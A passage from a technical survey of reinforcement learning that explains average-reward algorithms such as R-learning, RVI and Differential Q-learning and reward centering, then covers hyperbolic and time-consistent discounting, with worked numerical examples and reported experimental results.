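In some tasks this sum never converges. An agent that always goes right in the two-loop task earns an average of 0.4 per step. Subtracting that average from each reward gives a running total that, starting from state 0, cycles through −0.4, −0.8, −1.2, −1.6 and 0. *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2020) therefore defines the differential value as the long-run average of the running totals, which is −0.8 here.

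Separating the first reward from the rest gives the average-reward Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r − r̄ + v(s′)]

Compared with the discounted equation, γ has gone and r̄ has appeared as an extra unknown. The equation for optimal action values is

q(s, a) = Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r − r̄ + max_{a′} q(s′, a′)]

Wan and colleagues assume the task is communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Under this assumption, the second equation can be solved only if r̄ equals r*, the highest achievable average reward. The values are not unique, because adding the same number to all of them changes both sides of the equation equally. This does not affect the agent's choices, which depend only on differences between values.

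### Solving the two-loop task

Let the value of state 0 be 0. The last state of the right loop gives a reward of 2 and leads back to state 0, so its value is 2 − r̄. Each earlier state on the loop is worth r̄ less, and going right from state 0 is worth 2 − 5r̄. By the same reasoning, going left is worth 1 − 5r̄. The better of the two must equal the value of state 0, so 2 − 5r̄ = 0 and r̄ = 0.4. All the other values follow:

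| Loop | Choosing it in state 0 | Next state | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Left | −1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The value of −1 is exactly the reward lost by taking the left loop once, because that loop yields 1 in the time the right loop would have yielded 2. An agent that always goes left averages 0.2 per step. Relative to that average, one trip around the right loop gains 2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the agent can detect that its policy needs changing.

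### R-learning

Schwartz (1993), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, introduced R-learning, which adapts Q-learning to average reward. The agent keeps a table of values R(s, a) and an estimate ρ of the average. After action a in state s, with reward r and next state s′, it updates

R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + β[r − ρ + max_{a′} R(s′, a′) − R(s, a)]

If a has the highest value in s, the agent also updates the average:

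ρ ← ρ + α[r + max_{a′} R(s′, a′) − max_b R(s, b) − ρ]

where α and β are step sizes. The second update adds the change in value between states to the reward. With the values in the table above, every step around the right loop gives 0.4 by this measure: 0 + 0.4 − 0 on the first step, for example, and 2 + 0 − 1.6 on the last. Going left from state 0 gives only 1 − 1.6 − 0 = −0.6. If the agent included such exploratory actions, they would pull ρ below the average of the best policy.

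Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the agent is in the last state of the right loop, where the current value is 1. It receives the reward of 2 and returns to state 0, where the best value is 0.2. The target is 2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.9, so with β = 0.1 the value rises to 1.09. The adjusted reward is then 2 + 0.2 − 1.09 = 1.11, and with α = 0.01, ρ rises to about 0.308.

Schwartz designed R-learning partly to avoid what he called ramping. When average reward is positive, discounted values have to rise from zero to around r̄/(1−γ), and meanwhile the errors can hide the differences between actions. In a companion paper, *Thinking Locally to Act Globally* (1993), he tested this on a task with a short loop and a longer loop that paid more per step. The short loop's Q-values rose faster, so it looked better for much of training. R-learning was about seven times as fast as Q-learning at γ = 0.99 and more than forty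 times as fast at γ = 0.999.

R-learning must learn the average reward before it gains this advantage. When Schwartz added 100 to every reward in a 50-state task, learning stalled while ρ, the estimate of the average reward, rose from 0 to about 101. The tasks were small, and R-learning had no convergence proof.

### RVI Q-learning

Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar (2001), in *Learning Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Average Cost*, gave the first rigorous convergence analysis of Q-learning for average reward. One of their algorithms, RVI Q-learning, is based on relative value iteration, an older dynamic programming method. It has no separate estimate of the average:

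Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − f(Q) + max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The function f(Q) replaces ρ. In the simplest version, it is the current value of one fixed state and action, called the reference pair. This works because the solutions of the Bellman equation differ by a constant. If all the values are too high by 1, f(Q) is also too high by 1, and every update pulls the values down. They can settle only where f(Q) = r*. If the reference pair is going right from state 0, all the values in the table rise by 0.4, so going right is worth 0.4 and going left is worth −0.6.

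In the R-learning example, if going right has a value of 0.2, the RVI target is 2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 2, and a step size of 0.1 raises the value being updated from 1 to 1.1. The agent doesn't need a second step size or a special rule for exploratory actions, but its estimate of the average changes only when it next goes right from state 0.

The original proof covered only unichain tasks. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extended it to tasks in which the agent may permanently leave some states but can travel between all the others. The extended proof still does not cover the task in which the rover can get stuck in either of two valleys.

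In tasks of this kind, the Bellman equation can have solutions that differ by more than a constant. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays at either of two docks and 0 for a step between them. The best average is 1, and the Bellman equation holds whenever the docks' values differ by no more than 1. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) proved that RVI Q-learning converges to a connected set of solutions in such tasks. Under further conditions on the step sizes, it converges to a single solution, which depends on the agent's experience.

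The choice of reference pair affects how quickly RVI Q-learning learns. Wan and colleagues tested the algorithm on a queueing task with ten servers. The agent accepts or rejects the customer at the front of the queue, and accepting earns a reward equal to the customer's priority, which is 1, 2, 4 or 8. They tried all 88 state–action pairs as the reference, with 30 runs of 80,000 steps. Accepting a high-priority customer when two servers were free was a good reference pair, because it came up often under a good policy. Pairs in which all ten servers were free came up rarely and led to slow learning. To choose a good pair, a designer would have to know roughly what the best policy does.

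### Differential Q-learning

Wan and colleagues removed the reference pair. Their algorithm, Differential Q-learning, keeps an explicit estimate R̄ of the average, as R-learning does, but uses one temporal-difference error for both updates:

δ = r − R̄ + max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ
R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

where η is a positive constant. Unlike R-learning, it updates the average after exploratory actions too. This is safe because δ compares the outcome with the value of the action taken, not with the value of the best action. Once the values are correct, δ averages zero for good and bad actions alike.

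The table follows the algorithm through one trip around each loop. All estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and η = 0.2.

| Step | δ | New value of the action | New R̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left from state 0, reward 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Left loop, first state | −0.100 | −0.050 | 0.090 |
| Left loop, second state | −0.090 | −0.045 | 0.081 |
| Left loop, third state | −0.081 | −0.041 | 0.073 |
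| Left loop, last state | 0.427 | 0.214 | 0.116 |
| Right from state 0 | −0.116 | −0.058 | 0.104 |
| Right loop, first state | −0.104 | −0.052 | 0.094 |
| Right loop, second state | −0.094 | −0.047 | 0.084 |
| Right loop, third state | −0.084 | −0.042 | 0.076 |
| Right loop, last state, reward 2 | 2.424 | 1.212 | 0.318 |

The agent has collected a total reward of 3 in ten steps, and its estimate of the average is already 0.32. But going left still looks better in state 0, because the reward of 2 has affected only the value of the last state in the right loop. Each further trip around that loop spreads the effect back one state, so the agent must keep exploring long enough to learn that going right is better.

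The convergence proof relies on the fact that every change in R̄ is η times the change in some Q-value. R̄ therefore always equals η times the sum of all Q-values, plus a constant fixed at the start. In the table, the Q-values add up to 1.591, and 0.2 × 1.591 = 0.318. Differential Q-learning is thus a form of RVI Q-learning in which f(Q) is η times the sum of the Q-values and all the rewards are shifted by a constant. The original RVI proof did not cover this f, so Wan and colleagues extended the proof.

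They proved that R̄ converges to r* and the policy becomes optimal under five conditions:

- The task is communicating.
- The solution for q is unique up to a constant.
- The step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.
- The agent updates every state–action pair infinitely often.
- No pair receives a vanishing share of the updates compared with any other.

On the queueing task, Differential Q-learning did well over a wide range of α and η, and the best α did not depend on η. Differential Q-learning and RVI Q-learning both usually improved from a reward of about 2.2 per step, which is what accepting every customer earns, to about 2.6. The optimum was close to 2.7. RVI Q-learning could also do well with a good reference pair, so the main advantage of Differential Q-learning was that it needed less tuning.

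### Actions that take different amounts of time

These algorithms charge the agent r̄ for every step. If actions take different lengths of time, the charge has to depend on the duration τ. Researchers call such a problem a semi-Markov decision process, and an early algorithm for it, SMART, changes R-learning's update to

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r − ρτ + max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where ρ is now the reward per unit of time. If each loop in the two-loop task is a single action that takes five steps, going right is worth 2 − 0.4 × 5 = 0 and going left 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1, as before. An action that earned 3 in ten steps would also be worth −1, despite its larger reward.

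SMART estimates ρ as all the reward so far divided by all the time so far, so it reacts slowly if conditions change. A later version, Relaxed-SMART, divides a moving average of rewards by a moving average of durations. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ratio is wrong when rewards and durations are related, and proposes a modified harmonic mean of the individual reward rates. It reports better results than the earlier algorithms on a two-state problem and on Bitcoin trading data, both with volatile reward rates.

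However, the harmonic mean can differ from the paper's stated objective, total reward divided by total time. If one action earns 1 in an hour and the next earns 4 in two hours, the agent earns 5 in three hours, or 1.67 per hour. The harmonic mean of the two rates, 1 and 2, is 1.33. The harmonic mean is correct if every action earns the same reward, just as it gives the correct average speed over equal distances. For maximizing reward per hour, average reward divided by average time is the safer estimate.

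### Reward centering

An algorithm can also subtract the average reward and still discount by γ. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the expansion in the previous section, which splits a discounted value into the constant r̄(π)/(1−γ), the differential value, and a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1. In the two-loop task at γ = 0.99, always going right has a discounted value of 39.2 from state 0. The constant contributes 0.4/0.01 = 40 and the differential value contributes −0.8.

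The constant is the same in every state, so it doesn't show which states are better, but a standard algorithm has to learn it separately for each state. The paper's example is a three-state cycle with a reward of 3 on one step and 0 on the others. At γ = 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A 2% error in one estimate could hide the difference between the best and worst states. Subtracting the constant of 100 leaves values of 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

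To centre the rewards in Q-learning, the agent uses the updates of Differential Q-learning but with γ in the error:

δ = r − R̄ + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Centering does not change which policy is best at a given γ, because in a continuing task subtracting a constant from all rewards lowers every policy's value by the same amount. At γ = 0.8, a centered agent in the two-loop task would still learn to go left. Centering helps indirectly, by making it easier to learn with a γ close to 1.

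Naik and colleagues compared Q-learning with and without centering on the queueing task. They measured the size of the learned values in the states that the agent met late in training:

| Discount factor | Centred Q-learning | Standard Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 4.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 12.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 26.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.42 | 267.91 |
| 0.999 | 0.51 | 1,434.47 |

An agent that earns about 2.6 per step should have values near 260 at γ = 0.99 and near 2,600 at 0.999. The value in the last row is only 1,434, so the uncentred values were probably still climbing when training stopped, which is the ramping that Schwartz described. Learning became worse at high γ for many step sizes without centering, but with it, learning kept improving as γ rose to 1 for many values of η.

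The researchers then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward, which does not change the ranking of policies. At γ = 0.99, adding 8 raises every discounted value by 800. Standard Q-learning behaved very differently in the five versions, while the centred agent learned at about the same rate in all of them.

Similar results held with function approximation. In PuckWorld, where the agent pushes a puck to changing targets, and in a pendulum-balancing task, uncentred learning first improved and then worsened as γ rose, while centred learning did not worsen. In Catch, where the agent moves a crate to catch falling fruit, standard Q-learning already did well at high γ, and centring mattered mainly when the rewards were shifted. So the benefit of centring depends on both γ and how far the average reward is from zero.

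Centering could also make it easier to change γ during training. If the average reward is 1, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the constant part of an agent's values from 100 to 1,000. A standard agent has to relearn its values, but a centered agent can compute the new constant from R̄ and adjust the small remaining part. Naik and colleagues proposed this for algorithms that adapt their own γ but did not test it.

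### Why the average is hard to estimate

The simplest estimate of average reward is a running mean of the rewards received. This estimates the average reward of the policy that collected the data, which may not be the policy the agent is learning about. Suppose the agent is evaluating a policy that picks each loop half the time, which earns 0.3 per step, but its data come from a policy that picks the left loop 90% of the time. The running mean is then about 0.22.

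Wan and colleagues tested this case with an algorithm that updates its estimate of the average reward from the temporal-difference error. It weights each error by how much more or less likely the target policy was to take the action than the policy that collected the data. The error in its estimates of both the average reward and the values fell to zero. A similar test applied centering to a seven-state task where the correct average was 0.25. With data from a policy that favoured the more rewarding side, the running mean settled near 0.5, while the estimate based on the temporal-difference error came much closer to 0.25.

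With γ below 1, an error of k in the estimated average reward shifts every value by k/(1−γ). For example, an error of 0.25 at γ = 0.99 shifts every value by 25. This does not change the ranking of actions, but it brings back the large constant that centering is meant to remove.

The step size is another difficulty. Kim, Cho and Laber (2025), in *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning*, evaluated a fixed policy on a 100-state problem with the standard algorithm. Step sizes below 0.2 made learning slow, while larger ones soon made the error grow, and at 1.8 the estimates oscillated without improving. Their remedy is to put the new estimate on both sides of the update. For the average, with step size b, this means

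R̄_new = R̄ + b(r − R̄_new), which gives R̄_new = R̄ + [b/(1+b)](r − R̄)

If the average-reward estimate R̄ starts at 0, the reward is 1 and the step size b is 1.8, the ordinary update overshoots to 1.8, while the implicit update moves R̄ to 0.64. The implicit method also shrinks the step for the values, and shrinks it more when the features of recently visited states are large. Kim and colleagues found that the implicit version worked over a much wider range of step sizes without requiring extra computation.

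Differential Q-learning depends on a link between the temporal-difference error and the resulting change in value, and neural networks break that link. In a table, an update with error δ and step size α changes the value by αδ. In a linear model, it changes the value by αδ times the squared length of the state's feature vector. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, compared the error before an update with the error implied by the resulting change in value. The gap was larger for a bigger network playing the Atari game Breakout, and it shrank as learning converged. An average-reward algorithm can use either error to update its average-reward estimate R̄, and they show that the choice affects how well deep versions perform.

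Average-reward methods also have less theory behind them. With discounting, each sweep of dynamic programming multiplies the error by at most γ. Without it, two sets of value estimates that differ by 10 in every state still differ by 10 after a sweep. Rojas and Lee (2025) point out in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that average-reward methods therefore cannot use the standard convergence argument. The proofs for RVI Q-learning and Differential Q-learning cover only agents that store a separate value for each state and action. Wan and colleagues call this the most important limitation of their work, since the need for function approximation is a large part of the case for average reward.

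### Deep algorithms and the problem of resets

Most deep average-reward algorithms adapt discounted ones. Zhang and Ross (2021) adapted TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. RVI-SAC (2024) and average-reward soft actor-critic (2025) adapt soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC learns continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's joints, and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. RVI-SAC takes its value update from RVI Q-learning.

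Most benchmarks for average-reward algorithms consist of episodes. When a simulated robot falls, the episode ends and the simulator resets the robot. An average-reward agent needs a continuous stream of experience, so the designer has to decide how to treat a fall. Episodes also cause a problem for centering, which subtracts the average reward from each reward. If an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, every policy averages −1 per step. Centering then turns each reward into 0, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal sooner.

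Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, tested a version of SAC that keeps γ but subtracts a running average of the rewards and treats a reset as an ordinary move to a new state. The task was Hopper, in which a one-legged robot gets 1 point for every step on which it does not fall, plus a reward for forward speed. The agent learned to dive forwards, fall, and let the simulator stand it up again. Its average reward was higher than that of ordinary SAC in most runs, but it collected fewer than 1,000 points between resets, about what it would get for standing still.

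The constant reward of 1 explains much of the difference. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a robot that falls at step 100 loses 900 points. In a continuing task, it starts earning again after the reset, so it loses 1 point by falling. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the constant reward and added a penalty of 500 for each fall, a solution that Zhang and Ross had also used. The new algorithm then matched ordinary SAC on Hopper and did about as well on the other robots they tested. It was also less sensitive to γ, especially when γ was near 1.

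The designer still has to choose the penalty. Farrahi and Mahmood used 500 for Hopper, 100 for the two-legged Walker2d, and 50 for Ant and Humanoid. If a robot falls once every 100 steps, a penalty of 500 lowers its average reward per step by 5, and a penalty of 50 lowers it by 0.5. The penalty determines how much extra speed makes up for a fall. In the episodic task, this trade-off was set by ending the episode.

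Resets also help the agent explore. Farrahi and Mahmood trained a two-jointed robot arm to reach a series of targets, with a reward of 100 for each success. When the simulator returned the arm to its starting position every 50 steps, the agent learned the task. Without these resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, because the arm often stayed still or got stuck at the limit of a joint. They recovered the lost performance, including on a real robot with a camera, by making the policy more random whenever progress stalled or reversed.

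## The case for hyperbolic and other non-exponential discounting

A designer can keep discounting but change the shape of the curve, rather than replace discounting with average reward. An exponential curve correctly models the risk that a task will end only if that risk is constant over time and known.

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1+kt), where the positive number k sets how steeply the weight falls at first. At k = 1, the first step of delay halves the weight, but the tenth reduces it by only 9%.

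Fedus and colleagues cite many experiments in which people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount in roughly this way. In their example, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365 days. This switch, called a preference reversal, violates Koopmans's stationarity condition.

Hyperbolic weights reproduce the switch in preference as rewards get closer, which an exponential agent never makes. At k = 1 per day, $1.1 million tomorrow is worth $550,000 today, so the agent takes $1 million today instead. If both offers are delayed by a year, the $1 million is worth about $2,730 today and the $1.1 million about $3,000, so the agent prefers the larger offer.

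People's habits alone are no reason to build machines that share them. A better argument for hyperbolic weights starts from uncertainty about risk.

### Hyperbolic weights from an unknown hazard

Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that an unknown hazard rate can produce exactly the hyperbolic curve. Suppose the hazard rate λ is constant but the agent does not know its value. The agent then has to average the survival probability, e^(−λt), over its beliefs p(λ):

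s(t) = ∫₀^∞ p(λ) e^(−λt) dλ

Sozou considered the exponential distribution p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), under which low hazards are more likely than high ones and the mean hazard is k. Substituting it gives

s(t) = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) · 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1+kt)

An agent that weights each reward by this chance of surviving to collect it therefore discounts hyperbolically. The curve flattens because the agent is likely to reach a distant reward only if the hazard is low.

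The shape of the discount curve depends on the belief about the hazard. If every hazard from 0 to 2k is equally likely, the weight on a reward t steps away is (1 − e^(−2kt))/(2kt). The table compares three beliefs with the same mean hazard, 0.05 per step.

| Delay (steps) | Hazard known to be 0.05 | Uniform from 0 to 0.1 | Exponential, mean 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
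| 100 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* points out that averages over other distributions are only approximately hyperbolic. Still, any uncertainty about a constant hazard makes the discount rate fall with delay.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) suggests that a financial agent could weight a payment at time t by today's price of a bond that pays $1 at that time. When future interest rates are uncertain, these prices, and therefore the agent's weights, need not follow an exponential curve.

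Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so they bring back the problem of infinite returns in continuing tasks. Fedus and colleagues therefore consider only tasks that end. Moghimi and colleagues propose capping the ratio between successive weights. With k = 1 and a cap of 0.99, the curve is hyperbolic for roughly the first hundred steps and exponential after that.

### Which discount functions are time-consistent

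An agent is time-consistent if it wants to change its plan only when it gets new information. The economist Robert Strotz showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) that if a reward's weight depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind.

Let d(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away, with d(0) = 1. An agent compares a reward n steps away with one a step later using the ratio d(n+1)/d(n). As time passes, n shrinks but the rewards stay the same. The agent's choice is guaranteed not to change, whatever the sizes of the rewards, only if this ratio is the same at every n. If that ratio is γ, then d(n) = γ^n, which is exponential discounting.

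Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the weights to depend on the agent's age as well as on the delay. Let d_k(t) be the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent exactly when, for every k, there is a positive number a_k such that

d_k(t) = a_k · d_1(t) for all t ≥ k

The agent may rescale all its future weights by the same factor, but it may not change their ratios. Exponential weights meet this condition, but hyperbolic weights do not if the agent restarts them from the present at every step.

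A discount curve can pass the test without being exponential. For example, the agent can weight a reward at time t by 1/t², where t counts from the start of the agent's life. The ratios between the weights stay fixed because the weights themselves never change. The agent still becomes more patient with age, because the proportional drop from 1/t² to 1/(t+1)² shrinks as t grows. Its effective horizon is about 10 steps at time 10 and about 1,000 steps at time 1,000. Strotz's result does not rule this out, because the weight depends on the date of the reward and not only on the delay.

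### An agent that never carries out its plan

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) shows how much reward an agent can lose through time-inconsistent preferences. The simulated agent had a complete model of its environment. At each step it could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move along a path of six steps, the last of which gave 1,000. Always following the path earned 33,000 over 200 steps, compared with 792 for always taking the small reward.

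At one hyperbolic setting, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then follow the path. Taking the reward left it at the start, where the same plan again looked best. It therefore never followed the path, and it earned 792.

A steep hyperbolic curve, 1/(1+10t), shows how this can happen. Starting now puts the large reward five steps after the present one, so it is worth 1,000/51, or 19.6. Taking 4 first and then starting is worth 4 + 1,000/61, or 20.4. Taking 4 twice before starting is worth only 18.4. The best plan is therefore to delay by exactly one step, and it remains the best plan at the next step. (The agent in the study delayed at a gentler setting than its formula implies, so the pattern of behaviour is more reliable than the parameter values.)

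The agent would avoid repeated delay if it could commit itself to its first plan. It could also avoid it by predicting its own choices. If it expects to delay again at the next step, starting now is better (19.6 versus 18.4).

An action counted as inconsistent if it differed from the plan made one step earlier. There were no inconsistent actions with exponential discounting or at the other ten hyperbolic settings. Another test used discount weights of t^(−1.01), with t counted from the start of the agent's life. That agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between taking it and following the path, and finally always followed the path. It earned 15,412 with no inconsistent actions.

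### Survival is evidence about the hazard

Sozou's argument justifies only some preference reversals. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, distinguish two kinds. In the first, a person's preference differs between two separate pairs of offers, such as today against tomorrow and day 365 against day 366. In the second, a person changes an earlier choice as the date approaches. Many people, for example, would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but at the end of March they postpone it.

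Sozou's model explains why separate offers get different answers. But it predicts the opposite of procrastination as a date approaches, because an agent that has survived for a long time has evidence that the hazard is low and should have become more patient.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. After surviving until time τ, an agent with Sozou's beliefs still has an exponential distribution over hazards, but the mean has fallen from k to k/(1+kτ). Its weight for a reward at a later time t is now

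1 / [1 + k(t−τ)/(1+kτ)] = (1+kτ)/(1+kt)

An agent that updates its estimate of the hazard as it survives gives each future reward its original weight, 1/(1+kt), multiplied by a number that is the same for every reward. This meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition, so the agent is time-consistent. With k = 1, an agent that planned to wait for the $1.1 million on day 366 has a mean hazard estimate of 1/366 per day on day 365, so it still waits. It would take the $1 million only if it restarted the discount curve from day 365 and ignored the evidence from having survived for a year.

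An unknown hazard therefore supports hyperbolic weights at the start of a task, but not a fresh hyperbolic curve at every step.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain reversals over time through uncertainty about when rewards arrive. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a more nourishing blackberry bush that ripens later. Crows may eat the fruit first, and either crop may ripen early. Suppose that:

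- The raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 10.
- The blackberries are worth 15 and should ripen on day 20.
- Each crop has a 4% chance of ripening on any given earlier day.
- The crows arrive at a constant hazard of 0.1 per day.

At the start, the blackberries have the higher expected value, 5.6 against 4.7. If neither crop has ripened by day 9, the raspberries have the higher value, 9.1 against 7.8, because they are due the next day and the blackberries' chance of ripening early has shrunk. The bird should switch in response to this new information, though the same instinct could mislead it where rewards arrive on fixed dates.

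### Building hyperbolic values from exponential ones

Ordinary temporal-difference learning cannot estimate hyperbolic values directly, because the ratio between successive weights keeps changing and no fixed γ links one return to the next. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by learning many exponential value functions and combining them. Their method uses the integral

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1+kt)

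For k = 1 and t = 3, for instance, the average of γ³ over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/4, which is the hyperbolic weight at a delay of three steps. A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so under a fixed policy π the same average applies to whole value functions:

q_π^hyp(s, a) = ∫₀¹ q_π^(γ^k)(s, a) dγ

where the superscript γ^k on the right is the discount factor of an ordinary value function. More generally, any discount function of the form

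d(t) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γ^t dγ

can be built by giving the value function for each γ the weight w(γ). For the hyperbolic curve, one suitable choice is w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1).

An agent cannot learn infinitely many value functions, so Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a finite sum:

q^hyp(s, a) ≈ Σ_i (γ_{i+1} − γ_i) w(γ_i) q^(γ_i)(s, a)

The accuracy of the approximation depends on which discount factors are used. With k = 1 and ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.9, the sum gives a weight of 0.45 at a delay of one step, where the correct weight is 0.5. At nine steps it gives 0.057 instead of 0.1, and at 99 steps almost nothing instead of 0.01. Fedus and colleagues therefore place more of the values near 1. They keep the largest value below 1 because learning can become unstable there, so their approximation still gives too little weight to very distant rewards.

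The equation for whole value functions also requires all of them to describe the same policy. If each one instead describes the policy that is optimal for its own γ, their average can overstate what any single policy would achieve.

### Testing the idea in Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues designed a task called Pathworld to match the theory. The agent decides once which path to follow. Path a takes a² steps and gives a reward of a at the end, so path 5 gives 5 after 25 steps. In training, the agent faced no hazard and used hyperbolic discounting. In the test, each episode had a hidden hazard rate drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, and rewards counted in full if the agent survived to collect them.

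The true expected reward of path a is a/(1 + 0.05a²). The table gives the mean squared error of each agent's estimates across the paths, as reported in the paper. The last two columns, derived from the design, show which path each discount function ranks highest and that path's true expected reward.

| Discount function | Mean squared error | Preferred path | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
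| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 | 4 or 5 (tied) | 2.22 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.975 | 0.566 | 4 | 2.22 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 1.461 | 3 | 2.07 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 2.253 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 2.288 | 7 | 2.03 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.75 | 2.809 | 1 | 0.95 |

The hyperbolic agent's estimates are far more accurate, but the exponential agent with γ = 0.975 makes an equally good choice. Its errors would lead to a worse choice only if it had different options. For example, if only paths 2 and 8 were open, it would value path 2 at 1.81 and path 8 at 1.58 and choose path 2, although path 2 is actually worth 1.67 and path 8 is worth 1.90.

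The hyperbolic agent's advantage also depends on correct beliefs about the hazard. Its error rose to 0.493 when its k was twice the true value and to 0.814 when its k was half the true value, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential agent. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for γ = 0.975, so a well-chosen single γ was nearly as accurate.

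Pathworld cannot reveal time inconsistency because the agent makes only one decision per episode. It tests whether hyperbolic weights are right at the start of an episode, where Sozou's argument applies.

### Why the Atari gains do not favour hyperbolic choice

Fedus and colleagues then added their method to Rainbow, an Atari agent that combines DQN with several later improvements. One network processed the screen image, and separate outputs estimated the values for each γ. The agent that acted on the combined hyperbolic values beat ordinary Rainbow in 14 of 19 randomly chosen games.

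Unlike Rainbow, this agent learned values for many discount factors and chose its actions using hyperbolic discounting. To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers built Multi-Rainbow, which learned the same set of values but acted only on those for the largest γ, and it did about as well. The benefit therefore seems to have come from learning the extra values, which probably helped the network learn more useful features of the game.

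Across 60 games, Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow in 39 and lower in 18. It scored about 65,000 in Seaquest, compared with Rainbow's 11,800, but only about 900 in Private Eye, compared with Rainbow's 21,600. Each game had only three runs, so these individual results are uncertain. The extra predictions helped a simpler agent, C51, in nine of ten games. They combined less well with prioritised replay, which makes an agent train more often on experiences with large errors. The agent set these priorities by averaging the errors over all its discount factors, and early results suggested that using only the error for the largest γ worked better.

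The result does not show that hyperbolic choice is useless, because Atari games do not draw a new hidden hazard for each episode, and so the theory gives little reason to expect an advantage. The published settings included k = 0.01 and ten discount factors with a maximum of 0.99. If the hyperbolic agent used these settings, it lacked the long tail of a true hyperbolic curve. That curve gives a reward 500 steps away 17% of the weight of an immediate one, but no mixture of discount factors up to 0.99 can give it more than 0.7%. In relative terms, this agent would have been no more patient than an ordinary one with γ = 0.99.

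### Keeping to the original curve

Moghimi and colleagues identify another problem with the Atari agent. It combined its value functions with the same weights at every step, which restarted the hyperbolic curve each time. Like the agent that never set off, it could abandon a plan without having learned anything new.

To follow the curve from the start of the episode, the agent has to take the elapsed time into account. If d(t) is the weight fixed at the start for a reward at time t, the optimal values satisfy

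q_t(s, a) = E[R + (d(t+1)/d(t)) · max_{a′} q_{t+1}(s′, a′)]

The ratio d(t+1)/d(t) takes the place of γ and changes with time. When the task has a known last step, the agent can calculate these values backwards from the end. For larger problems, Moghimi and colleagues keep the idea of combining exponential values but change the weights as the episode proceeds. If w_i is the initial weight of discount factor γ_i, its weight at time t is

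w_i γ_i^t / Σ_j w_j γ_j^t

Suppose an agent starts with equal weights on γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. After five steps, the weights are 5% and 95%. If each γ is a possible chance of surviving a step, these are the beliefs the agent should hold under Bayes' rule after surviving five steps. The agent becomes more patient as it updates, and its plan stays consistent.

Moghimi and colleagues compared the time-consistent agent with the version that keeps its weights fixed, using three runs on each of 50 Atari games. The time-consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18% and a mean of 40%. It also did considerably better than a time-inconsistent agent that received the elapsed time as an input, so the extra information alone does not explain the gain.

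This comparison is between two ways of applying a hyperbolic curve, so it does not show that hyperbolic discounting beats exponential discounting. Part of the gain may come from a longer horizon, since the weights soon shift almost entirely to the largest γ. Late in a long episode, the time-consistent agent therefore behaves much like an exponential one. Moghimi and colleagues consider exponential discounting adequate when a long task needs strong regularisation to keep learning stable. They think other curves are mainly useful for modelling human-like preferences and financial problems where interest rates determine the weights.

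## Learning values at many horizons at once

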